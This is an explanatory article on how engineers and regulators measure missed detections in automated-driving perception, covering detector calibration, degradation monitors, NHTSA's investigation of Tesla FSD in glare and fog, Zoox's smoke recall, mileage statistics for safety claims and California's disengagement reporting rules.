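The detector is perfectly calibrated in clear air, but in fog it is overconfident by 20, 15 and 5 percentage points in the three groups of boxes. The usual summary, expected calibration error, weights each gap by its group's share of the boxes, which gives 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 12.5 points.

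As with recall, an average over mostly clear weather would hide the problem. Engineers can rescale the scores using labelled data, but fog would need its own correction, and the car would have to detect that it is in fog before applying it.

Calibration also covers only the boxes the detector returns. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians in the fog, and the detector returns 50 boxes with a score of 0.9, of which 45 are correct. Its scores are perfectly calibrated even though it has missed 55 pedestrians.

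### How often monitors miss

The lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built flagged 95% of the frames with a missed object, but also 76% of those without one. If 100 out of 1,000 frames contained a missed object, the monitor would flag 95 of those and 684 of the other 900, so only about one alarm in eight would be justified. Passengers would not tolerate so many false alarms, so a company would have to make the monitor less sensitive, and it would then overlook more than 5% of the frames with a missed object.

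A per-frame rate has the same drawback for a monitor as for a detector. A monitor that flags no frames until the car is deep in the dust, then flags every frame, could have a good per-frame rate and still warn the driver too late. Engineers need to count the encounters in which the warning came early enough for the car to stop.

Engineers also need to know whether the monitor and the detector fail in the same encounters. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians in low sun and its detector misses 50 of them, while its monitor recognizes the glare in 900 of the 1,000 encounters. If their failures are unrelated, about five of the 50 misses come without a warning. If the monitor tends to fail in the same glare that causes the detector to fail, as many as 40 could come without one. The monitor recognizes glare in 90% of all encounters either way, so its rate over the 50 encounters in which the detector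 missed someone is more useful.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has been investigating a possible failure of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. The agency opened the investigation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which Tesla cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) estimates that 2,410,002 cars had the system.

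In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its perception system and relying on cameras alone. It developed a degradation detection system at that time and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency's summary closing this first stage, the fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 and Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA gives only the dates.

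By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. In those it had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses showed NHTSA further crashes in similar surroundings where the system warned late or not at all. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, so the detector and the monitor had both failed.

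NHTSA changed its description of the suspected defect during the investigation. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it described a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A car can have the second defect even if its cameras perform as well in fog as anyone could reasonably expect.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its update may have affected three of them if it had been installed at the time. "Affected" is a weaker claim than "prevented", since an earlier alert might still have come too late. By Tesla's estimate, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. All nine crashes happened without the update, so they can't be used to identify any harm it might do. Tesla would need to run both versions on a random sample of drives in poor visibility to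 find conditions that only the old version recognized.

Other crashes may be missing from the count. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. The agency has not published details of those limitations, but if some crash records carry no label for fog, for example, a search for crashes in fog would miss them.

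A company could make the same mistake by searching for crashes in which the car reported poor visibility, which would leave out every crash in which the monitor failed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the first list of questions to Tesla, mentioned conditions the car had detected and conditions consumers had alleged in its definition of a relevant crash. When NHTSA wrote to Tesla again in 2026, it added conditions identified in an assessment after the crash.

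Nine crashes show that the system can fail in ordinary weather, but they don't give a failure rate. Investigators started from crashes, so they would rarely hear of a drive in which FSD recognized the glare and the driver took over. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let the agency calculate a crash rate per mile. A rate for fog would also require the mileage driven in fog, which NHTSA did not request.

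On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage of investigation. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, and investigators are also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. The agency is concerned about the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", although in March it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

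### The questions NHTSA put to Tesla's engineers

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, the agency asks what Tesla's engineers believe their system can detect and how they know.

Request 8 is the most direct. NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which the system detects objects, and the maximum distance at which it classifies them, in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has no such figures, it must provide comparable test data. If it has neither, it must describe how it expects performance to differ from performance in ideal conditions, "including the basis for that understanding".

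The difference between detecting and classifying matters if the car brakes only for objects it has classified. Suppose a car in fog detects something on the road at 60 metres but can't classify it as a pedestrian until 35 metres. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it could stop in time from 86 km/h if it braked on detection, but only from 64 km/h if it waited for classification.

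Even a truthful answer to Request 8 might not be very useful, because NHTSA did not specify an object or a detection rate. If a system has detected a lorry at 200 metres once in 20 attempts, 200 metres is arguably its maximum detection distance, but nobody should use that figure to choose a speed. A better question would have been at what distance the system detects 99% of pedestrians. The list also omits dust, which was present in some of the original crashes. NHTSA did ask Tesla to state the severity of each condition, such as the density of the fog, without which a detection distance in fog means very little.

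Request 7 covers degradation detection. Tesla has to list the conditions that the system recognizes and drives through, those in which it hands control to the driver, and any that "the system cannot recognize". For handovers, NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognize an obscurity after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages, along with any braking or steering by the car. With these figures, the agency could do the hidden lorry calculation above with real values.

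The question about conditions the system can't recognize is the hardest to answer well. Engineers can list only the conditions they have found, so a short list could mean that the monitor is good or that Tesla has barely tested it. NHTSA could tell which by comparing the list with the test records it asks for elsewhere in the letter. If low sun on a wet road appears in neither, Tesla probably hasn't tested the monitor in that condition.

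In Request 15, NHTSA requires Tesla to give the number of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses for two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", with the threshold for each. These counts would show how often the software fails to notice impaired vision. If it caught 920 of 1,000 cases, for example, it missed 8%. NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the data contain, but not how many the software missed under each condition. A monitor that caught nearly all the fog but little of the dust could therefore still have a low overall miss rate.

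The agency is also interested in what Tesla gave up to reduce false alarms. In Request 16, it asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the system missed more as a result. Request 14 concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen could miss a silent yellow alert even if the monitor recognized the fog in time.

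Request 11 is the closest the letter comes to a scored forecast. For each relevant change to the system, Tesla must give the reduction in crash rate it expected and the reduction that followed, if any. NHTSA had asked for the same two figures in November 2024. The answers would show how good the engineers' judgement was if they recorded their expectations before each release, but much less if they reconstructed them afterwards for the regulator.

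In Request 4, NHTSA asks for emails, meeting notes and test records related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers believed. It could be a list of crashes that radar had prevented, or an old argument for keeping radar that later tests overturned. The related records might settle this, particularly if they contain test results from before the change to cameras.

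In Request 12, NHTSA quotes 15 of Tesla's public statements. They include the claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla must say whether each statement is consistent with the system's intended capabilities and, separately, with the capabilities it has demonstrated in testing or use. The statements are poor evidence of what engineers believe, since companies write such posts to sell cars. Tesla's answers would be better evidence, particularly where the intended and demonstrated capabilities differ.

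In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In Request 3, NHTSA also asks for a technical description of this capability, the test results and a list of the cars and software versions that have it. Better use of the camera's raw readings might recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it couldn't reveal a pedestrian where the pixels had already reached their maximum reading, and it would do little about dust between the camera and the pedestrian.

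### Tesla's position and its replies

A driver who sees fog doesn't know how much of the road the cameras can see through it, and glare can blind a camera mounted high on the windscreen while the driver sits in the shade of the sun visor. Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ system after pedestrian killed* reports Tesla's general position that the system can't drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. That reasonably describes the driver's duty, and on this view an attentive driver sees the fog and takes over without an alert. But NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was their job to intervene.

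The argument about attentive drivers doesn't apply to a car without a driver. In May 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla how it planned to evaluate the technology for its robotaxis and pointed out that the investigation into poor visibility was still open.

Tesla has kept much of its evidence confidential. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers data on eight incidents, argues that publication would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing how Tesla's software works, what it can do and how the company investigates incidents. An earlier reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The concern about competitors may be genuine, but outsiders can't check Tesla's estimate that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes.

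Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that Tesla asked for six more weeks for eight of the requests and that the agency agreed. The answers on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the nine crashes and expected crash reductions were then due on 23 September. Those on detection distances, unrecognized conditions and the monitor's misses were still due on 12 August. Tesla did not ask for more time for these, perhaps because it had the figures ready or had few to give. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after 13 October 2026, still describes the investigation as current and does not mention a decision. If Tesla again asks for confidentiality, the public may never see the answers it gives NHTSA.

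### Zoox's recall over heavy smoke

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, found a similar weakness in cars that have no driver to warn. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty robotaxis came to a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. The robotaxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote Zoox employee then guided it as it reversed, and emergency responders put out cones. Zoox identified no injuries.

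Zoox's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The recall covered all 105 vehicles with the software, which Zoox had been using on public roads since 23 April. Zoox described the fix as an improvement to an existing ability to detect smoke, so its engineers had already considered smoke, but the system did not detect it well enough at such scenes.

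Zoox left the cause field blank. The hard braking shows that the vehicle eventually responded to something, but that could have been the smoke, a fire engine or a person. The software may have detected the smoke too late, or detected it in time and continued anyway, and these failures would need different fixes.

Zoox reviewed its records for similar events and concluded that this was the only one. It did not explain how it searched. If it looked for drives in which the software had reported smoke, it would have missed any in which the software failed to detect smoke. Zoox also did not say how many times its vehicles had met heavy smoke, so readers cannot calculate how often the system failed in those conditions.

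Zoox acted quickly. NHTSA received the first version of the filing on 8 July, 18 days after the event, and by then Zoox had already strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. Those measures help only with fires that Zoox learns about in time. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the top US car safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers the week before the recall became public. Zoox released the new software to the whole fleet on 15 July. It published no test results with the filing, so outsiders can't tell how thick or how close the smoke must be before the new version detects it.

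## Testing on real roads

When one of its robotaxis drove into heavy smoke, Zoox discovered that its software could fail to detect such smoke. Companies test on public roads partly to find such failures under supervision. The robotaxi company Waymo explains in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that road testing reveals unknown risks, supplies new scenarios for track tests and shows whether Waymo's simulator matches reality.

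A road test also includes the consequences of detection, whereas a detector's output can't change what happens next in a recording. On the road, a late detection leads to late braking, and the pedestrian may stop, run or step back in response. The software also has to work on the car's own computer, with dirty sensors and real delays. But road driving isn't labeled, so nobody knows the system missed a pedestrian unless something else draws attention to it.

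### Planning a road test

The routes and weather in a road test determine which of the engineers' beliefs it can check. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a safety driver. The cars' operational design domain, the conditions they were designed to drive in, included night driving and roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, but not heavy rain or dust storms.

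A team can choose routes where rare objects are more common. If its cars meet a wheelchair user once in 10,000 miles on ordinary routes and once in 500 miles near a hospital, the hospital routes will give 20 times as many encounters per mile. But many of those encounters will be at marked crossings in daylight, so the recall measured there will not apply to someone crossing a dark road elsewhere.

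The team also has to decide whether to use a safety driver. Schwall and colleagues point out that a safety driver reduces the risk of a crash but also hides what the car would have done alone. Without one, the team sees what the car does, but a pedestrian could be hurt if the team is wrong about what the car can detect. Companies therefore need good evidence before they remove the safety driver, and much of it comes from driving in which someone could intervene.

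New software can run alongside the version that controls the car, receiving the same sensor data but unable to steer or brake. Engineers often call this shadow mode. Suppose the car meets 10,000 pedestrians. Both versions detect 9,650 of them in time, only the new one detects another 150, only the old one detects another 50, and both miss the remaining 150. Recall is 97% for the old version and 98% for the new one. The comparison is fair because both versions had the same encounters.

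If the team reviews only the 200 disagreements, it will learn that the new version is better but won't find the 150 pedestrians that both versions missed. Silent running also can't show directly how the new version would drive. If the new version had been driving and had braked earlier, the car would have been somewhere else a second later, with a different view of the road.

Companies usually expand the ODD in stages. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes a first stage in a small area, perhaps at low speed and in fair weather, often with a safety driver or remote help. The next stage is paid service in a wider ODD, with stricter reliability requirements. The practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues had no universal threshold for moving to the next stage. If the evidence was weak, they could restrict the ODD, test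 more or redesign the system.

Each expansion is also a good time to score the engineers' forecasts, for example of recall on rainy nights, against the results of supervised driving. If the company adds rain and a new city at the same time, it will have more trouble explaining a poor result.

### How many miles a claim requires

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Suppose an automated car has the same death rate. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. If the car drives that far without a death, the company can claim with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation is the same as for a detection test with no misses, and the required distance is roughly three divided by the death rate.

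The figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organization RAND. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. By the same method, one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 deaths would be expected. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that distance.

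Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would support a claim to match that rate. But these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, so a company that retrains its software every month can't simply add up the miles from all the versions.

The same arithmetic applies to detection. To support a claim of 99% recall for an object, a team needs about 300 encounters with it and no misses. If its cars meet the object once in 10,000 miles, the team needs about 3 million miles. The RAND fleet could drive that far in 50 days, but ten cars driving eight hours a day would take about four years. If only one encounter in 20 happens at night in rain, the team needs 60 million miles to support the same claim for those conditions.

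The team also has to find the encounters in which the detector missed the object, or measured recall will be 100%. At 25 mph, 3 million miles is 120,000 hours of driving, so nobody will watch it all.

### What prior evidence can save

Kalra and Paddock's calculation doesn't use anything the company learned before the road test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a Bayesian method, which starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. They suppose that an assessor is 90% confident, before any road driving, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and they make the least favourable assumptions consistent with this belief. Under these assumptions, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers.

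The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is very safe, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. In the worst case, a car that isn't very safe is barely worse than human drivers. Such a car would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with about 99% for the very safe car. A drive that long without a death is therefore 2.1 times as likely if the car is very safe, which raises the odds to about 19 to 1.

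If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the same method requires 476 million miles, far more than the RAND calculation. Starting with 90% confidence saves 206 million miles compared with RAND, but only if that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Confidence in a learned detector is harder to justify that way, but a record of accurate forecasts on earlier tests would help.

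Engineers can apply the method to a rare object too. Suppose they are 90% sure that the detector misses it in at most 0.1% of encounters, and want 95% confidence that it misses less than 1%. By the same worst-case reasoning, they need 83 encounters without a miss, or about 830,000 miles instead of 3 million. With 10% initial confidence, they would need 568 encounters, or 5.7 million miles, so an overconfident engineer would stop testing much too early.

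Zhao and colleagues' method can't support a safety claim stronger than the assessor's prior belief. If the assessor believes only that the car is probably 100 times safer than human drivers, no number of miles without a death will establish that it is 200 times safer. The method's cautious assumptions also increase the miles needed when deaths occur. After 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND analysis.

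Evidence from one city or software version also transfers less well to another than people might expect. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants to make the same safety claim in a second. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million more. That is more than the first city required, because the assessor's belief that the second city is probably no worse is weaker than the belief they started with about the car's safety in the first. The same calculation applies to new software, so a company that retrains its detector has to justify its confidence that the new version is no worse.

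### How few missed detections reach the engineers

Engineers learn about many road failures from disengagements, when a human driver takes over. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) classify disengagements as failures of the whole system and perception errors as failures of one module. Most perception errors happen without a disengagement.

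Suppose a test fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians and its perception system misses 1,000 of them, including 200 on unlit roads. The invented numbers below show how many of those misses the engineers might learn about.

| Stage | Missed pedestrians | Of these, on unlit roads |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses the pedestrian | 1,000 | 200 |
| The car should have slowed or steered but doesn't | 100 | 20 |
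| The safety driver notices and takes over | 70 | 6 |
| The car saves a usable recording | 60 | 5 |
| A reviewer identifies the missed detection | 40 | 3 |

Most of the misses disappear at the second stage because the pedestrian is on the pavement or has already crossed, so the car drives as it would have if it had detected them. In some of the remaining 100, the pedestrian gets out of the way before the safety driver reacts. A safety driver who has watched the car drive well for hours may also be slow to notice a problem. Later, the car may save too little sensor data, or a reviewer may blame the planner or decide that the safety driver was being cautious.

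An engineer who counted only the 40 confirmed misses would calculate a recall of 99.96%, but the true figure is 99%. The confirmed misses are also unrepresentative. Unlit roads account for 20% of all misses but only 7.5% of those the reviewer found, because the safety driver also struggles to see people in the dark, so the engineers might conclude that darkness is a minor problem.

To correct this, the team can label randomly chosen stretches of driving, whether or not anyone took over. If those stretches contained 3,000 pedestrians and the labellers marked every one, the team would expect to find about 30 misses, including six on unlit roads. That is twice as many misses on unlit roads as the team found from all the takeovers, and the sample would also include the harmless misses that reveal the same weakness.

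### Reviewing takeovers at Vay

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 183 interventions at Vay, a German company whose drivers operate cars remotely over a video link. The drivers were human, so the study provides no failure rates for learned perception. However, a safety driver sat in each car and took over when the remote driver made a mistake, much as in a test of an automated car, so the study still shows what reviewers can learn from a takeover.

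The 25 remote drivers covered about 14,300 km in Las Vegas, in daylight and on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph. Reviewers later used video to classify each intervention. In 69 cases the remote driver reacted badly or too late to other road users or obstacles, in 41 the car was leaving its lane, in 35 the driver braked too late for a sign or signal, and in 14 a traffic light had turned red. The other 24 had various causes.

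Engineers can't tell from late braking alone whether a driver saw the sign or light. At Vay the reviewers could often tell, because the remote drivers said aloud what they were doing. In 27 of the 35 late-braking cases, the driver had less than 200 km of experience. In 25 of those 27, the driver recognized the sign or light and called it out but did not brake enough. In the other two, the driver was watching other road users and did not react.

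For an automated car, the equivalent evidence is the recorded list of detected objects. If the pedestrian was on the list two seconds before the takeover, the reviewer should examine the planner. If not, the reviewer can check whether the sensor captured the pedestrian, whether the network produced a box and whether the confidence threshold removed it. A company that saves only video can't distinguish these causes.

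Speaking aloud also helped the safety drivers, who could intervene when a remote driver departed from an announced plan. In an automated car, the safety driver may have to guess from the car's movement whether it has detected a pedestrian. A screen showing the detected objects can help, but the safety driver can't study it and watch the road at the same time.

The 183 cases leave out interventions caused by technical failures or by other road users, and Hans and Adamy couldn't determine whether each intervention had been necessary. Interventions became less frequent over each driver's first 400 km, which Hans and Adamy interpret as learning. Some of the decline could also have come from safety drivers becoming more relaxed, and the same could be true of a similar decline in tests of an automated car.

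### Replaying a takeover

When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian, nobody sees whether the car would have braked by itself. Developers try to find out by replaying the event in simulation. In the method Schwall and colleagues describe, Waymo gives its driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. The software then calculates how the car would have driven for the next few seconds.

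A program compares this simulated path with the recorded positions of everyone else. If the car would have overlapped with another road user, a second simulation estimates how that person would have reacted. For example, the car might start to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the safety driver might take over to maintain speed. In the replay, the car slows as planned and the vehicle behind appears to hit it, because that vehicle never had to brake on the real road. Waymo therefore uses a model of human driving to simulate the following driver's response before it counts a collision.

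For 2019, Waymo found 27 cases in which contact would have occurred if the driver had not taken over. It reports no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. If both figures cover the same events, there were at least 27,000 disengagements, most of them unrelated to safety. Waymo counts every exit from automated driving as a disengagement, which is a broader definition than the one used for California's published figures.

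The results depend on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. In one simulation, Waymo's car came to a full stop for a vehicle driving the wrong way, and the vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver, who seemed impaired or tired, would not have swerved. Under a different assumption, the simulation could have shown no collision. Waymo's models give one response to each situation, although the company acknowledges that people's reaction times vary. Outsiders can't rerun the simulations because the models are proprietary. Schwall and colleagues call this kind of simulation informative but not definitive.

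A replay meant to show whether engineers understood the car they were testing should use the software version that was driving at the time. Waymo replayed the 2019 events this way because engineers had used those events to improve later versions. A newer version may pass the replay because its developers fixed that particular event, so the team should also test it on similar encounters not used in development.

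Sensor data can also limit a replay. If the safety driver stopped 30 metres from a pedestrian, the car never recorded the view from 15 metres. To determine whether the detector would have found the pedestrian at that distance, the developers would have to simulate the closer view, and the simulated result can be wrong.

Automated decisions need the same kind of review. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor allows the movement and nobody else interferes, engineers can judge the decision by what happened next. If it intervenes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that the intervention was necessary, so engineers have to work out what would have happened without it.

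The log also needs to record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can become too confident, even when using cautious statistics. In one of their examples, an assessor who sees a single failure and knows its type can never regain the required confidence, however many correct decisions follow, because the assessor's original beliefs allowed that a good monitor might never fail in that way. An assessor who doesn't know the type can regain it, but only because the log leaves out the reason for doubt.

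Engineers can lose the same kind of detail if they record only whether a replay ended in contact. If the detector missed a simulated pedestrian who then moved out of the way, the event would count as harmless even though the detector had failed. Waymo says it also checks its replays for near misses and uses other measures. The most useful measure for checking a belief about detection is when the pedestrian first appeared on the list of objects, compared with when the car needed to start braking.

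## Reading disengagement and crash reports

When a company's engineers replay a takeover, they can check whether a pedestrian was on the car's list of detected objects. Regulators, researchers and engineers at other companies rarely have that list, so they depend mainly on what the company reports. For more than a decade, the best-known reports were the ones California required on disengagements during tests. In April 2026 the state adopted rules that replace them with new reports, which should reveal more about false alarms but may omit many missed detections.

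### What companies had to report in California

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of automated driving when a failure in the technology was detected or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a driverless car, it meant a deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

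A company with a testing permit had to submit a report by 1 January each year covering the twelve months to the end of November, including each vehicle's monthly mileage in automated mode. For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. It also had to describe the cause, including factors such as weather and roadworks, in language a non-technical person could understand.

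The rule did not require the company to state whether the car had detected the object in its path, how far away the object was or which part of the software had failed. A hypothetical entry might read "test driver took over for a pedestrian on a wet road". The car may have missed the pedestrian, detected the pedestrian too late, or been about to brake when the driver took over.

Who initiated a disengagement is a small clue to its cause. If the software handed over control, it had detected some problem. A missed pedestrian often triggers no warning, so missed detections are more likely to be among the takeovers that test drivers initiated. But drivers also take over because of planning errors, and sometimes when they don't need to.

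Companies also had to decide which takeovers to report. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The old rule's wording is narrower. If test drivers took over 100 times and the company judged that safety required 10 of those takeovers, it could report 10 under the rule's wording or 100 under the DMV's description for the same driving.

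The reports left out a lot of driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to include simulation, private roads, tests in other states or systems that need a person to monitor the road. They also didn't have to report disengagements by cars under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from the start of 2023 to September 2025, a little over half of them with passengers. All companies logged about 22 million test miles in the three years to November 2025, so the disengagement reports probably covered only a minority of automated driving in the state.

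Test mileage also changed sharply from year to year. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4,498,066 miles for the year to November 2024, compared with over 9 million in each of the years before and after. If disengagements had halved in 2024, the reason might have been only that the cars drove half as far.

New companies' failures took a long time to appear in public reports. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* explains that two companies that received permits in 2023 did not have to file their first reports until 1 January 2025. Engineers elsewhere might therefore have waited almost two years to read about a failure, and the company had probably retrained its software by then.

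### Deciding whether perception was to blame

To calculate what share of disengagements perception caused, researchers have to sort the companies' descriptions into categories. The result depends on how they treat the vague ones, as this invented set of 100 descriptions shows.

| Wording of the entry | Number of entries | Strict coding | Generous coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Software did not detect a pedestrian" | 20 | Perception | Perception |
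| "Test driver took over for a pedestrian" | 45 | Unknown | Perception |
| "Car planned to enter the wrong lane" | 20 | Planning | Planning |
| "Sensor lost power" | 15 | Hardware | Hardware |

Perception is responsible for 20% of the disengagements under the strict coding and 65% under the generous one. Even entries classified the same way under both codings may be misclassified. For example, a car may have planned to enter the wrong lane because it missed a lane marking, in which case the fault began in perception.

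Researchers can use a language model to apply the same coding rule to thousands of entries, but the model can't recover facts the company left out. High agreement between two people, or between a person and a program, shows only that they interpret the wording the same way. To check the categories, someone would have to compare a sample of entries with the cars' logs.

One company's wording can also dominate the total. Suppose one company files 800 entries and describes every one as a "perception error", while four others file 50 each and never use the phrase. Perception then accounts for 80% of all entries. Researchers should report each company's share separately and list the phrases they counted.

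This problem is realistic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier analyses of California's reports, by Favarò and colleagues (2017) and Banerjee and colleagues (2018), as evidence that reporting practices and driving conditions differ substantially between companies. A study's figure for disengagements attributed to "machine learning" could also be accurate and still be far higher than the share caused by missed detections, because both perception and planning may use learned software.

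Other researchers avoid the question of cause. For example, a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues review, models how often disengagements recur. A 2024 study by Pan and colleagues does count perception errors, but its data come from a simulator, where the true position of every object is known.

### California's new reports

The DMV announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others will start over the following months. The announcement gives no date for the new reports and refers readers to the regulatory documents. The disengagement reports released in February 2026, which cover testing through November 2025, are probably the last complete annual set.

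Companies will now report system failures, immobilized vehicles and miles driven for both test cars and cars in commercial service. They will also report hard braking, but only for test cars. The DMV expects operational data monthly or quarterly, a clear improvement on waiting a year or more.

According to the *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV dropped disengagement reports after commenters argued that companies were spending effort on routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. The department agreed and concluded that the old reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. A good argument for the change is that judging a company by its number of takeovers gives it a reason to discourage test drivers from intervening early, even though early intervention makes testing safer.

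However, the new definition of a system failure may exclude ordinary missed detections. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its driving task "on a sustained basis". Companies have to report it when a test driver takes over in response. A camera that stops working clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a detector that misses one person in a dark coat does, because nothing has broken and the car may drive normally a second later.

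A company could argue that such a miss isn't a malfunction. The DMV could reply that the driving task includes detecting and classifying objects, and that the definition covers situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". If companies adopt the narrower interpretation, they will stop reporting takeovers for missed pedestrians. The old rule covered these takeovers whenever safety required the driver to take control, even if nothing had malfunctioned.

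The hard-braking reports will capture some late detections. A test car's braking counts if it decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph has to stop for a pedestrian, and its brakes respond half a second after detection. It needs to exceed the deceleration threshold only if the pedestrian is less than about 32 metres away when first detected. If engineers expected detection at 60 metres and it happened at 40, the car could stop at 3.8 metres per second squared, and the company would have nothing to report. The company would also not have to report hard braking on a street with a 25 mph limit.

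A hard-braking report must give the type of object the car perceived as the reason to brake. Of the new reports, this one comes closest to showing the perception system's own output, and it could help reveal false alarms. But "pedestrian" in a report means that the software perceived a pedestrian, and a reader would need the video to find out whether anyone was there. If the software misses a real pedestrian and the car continues without braking, there is no braking event to report.

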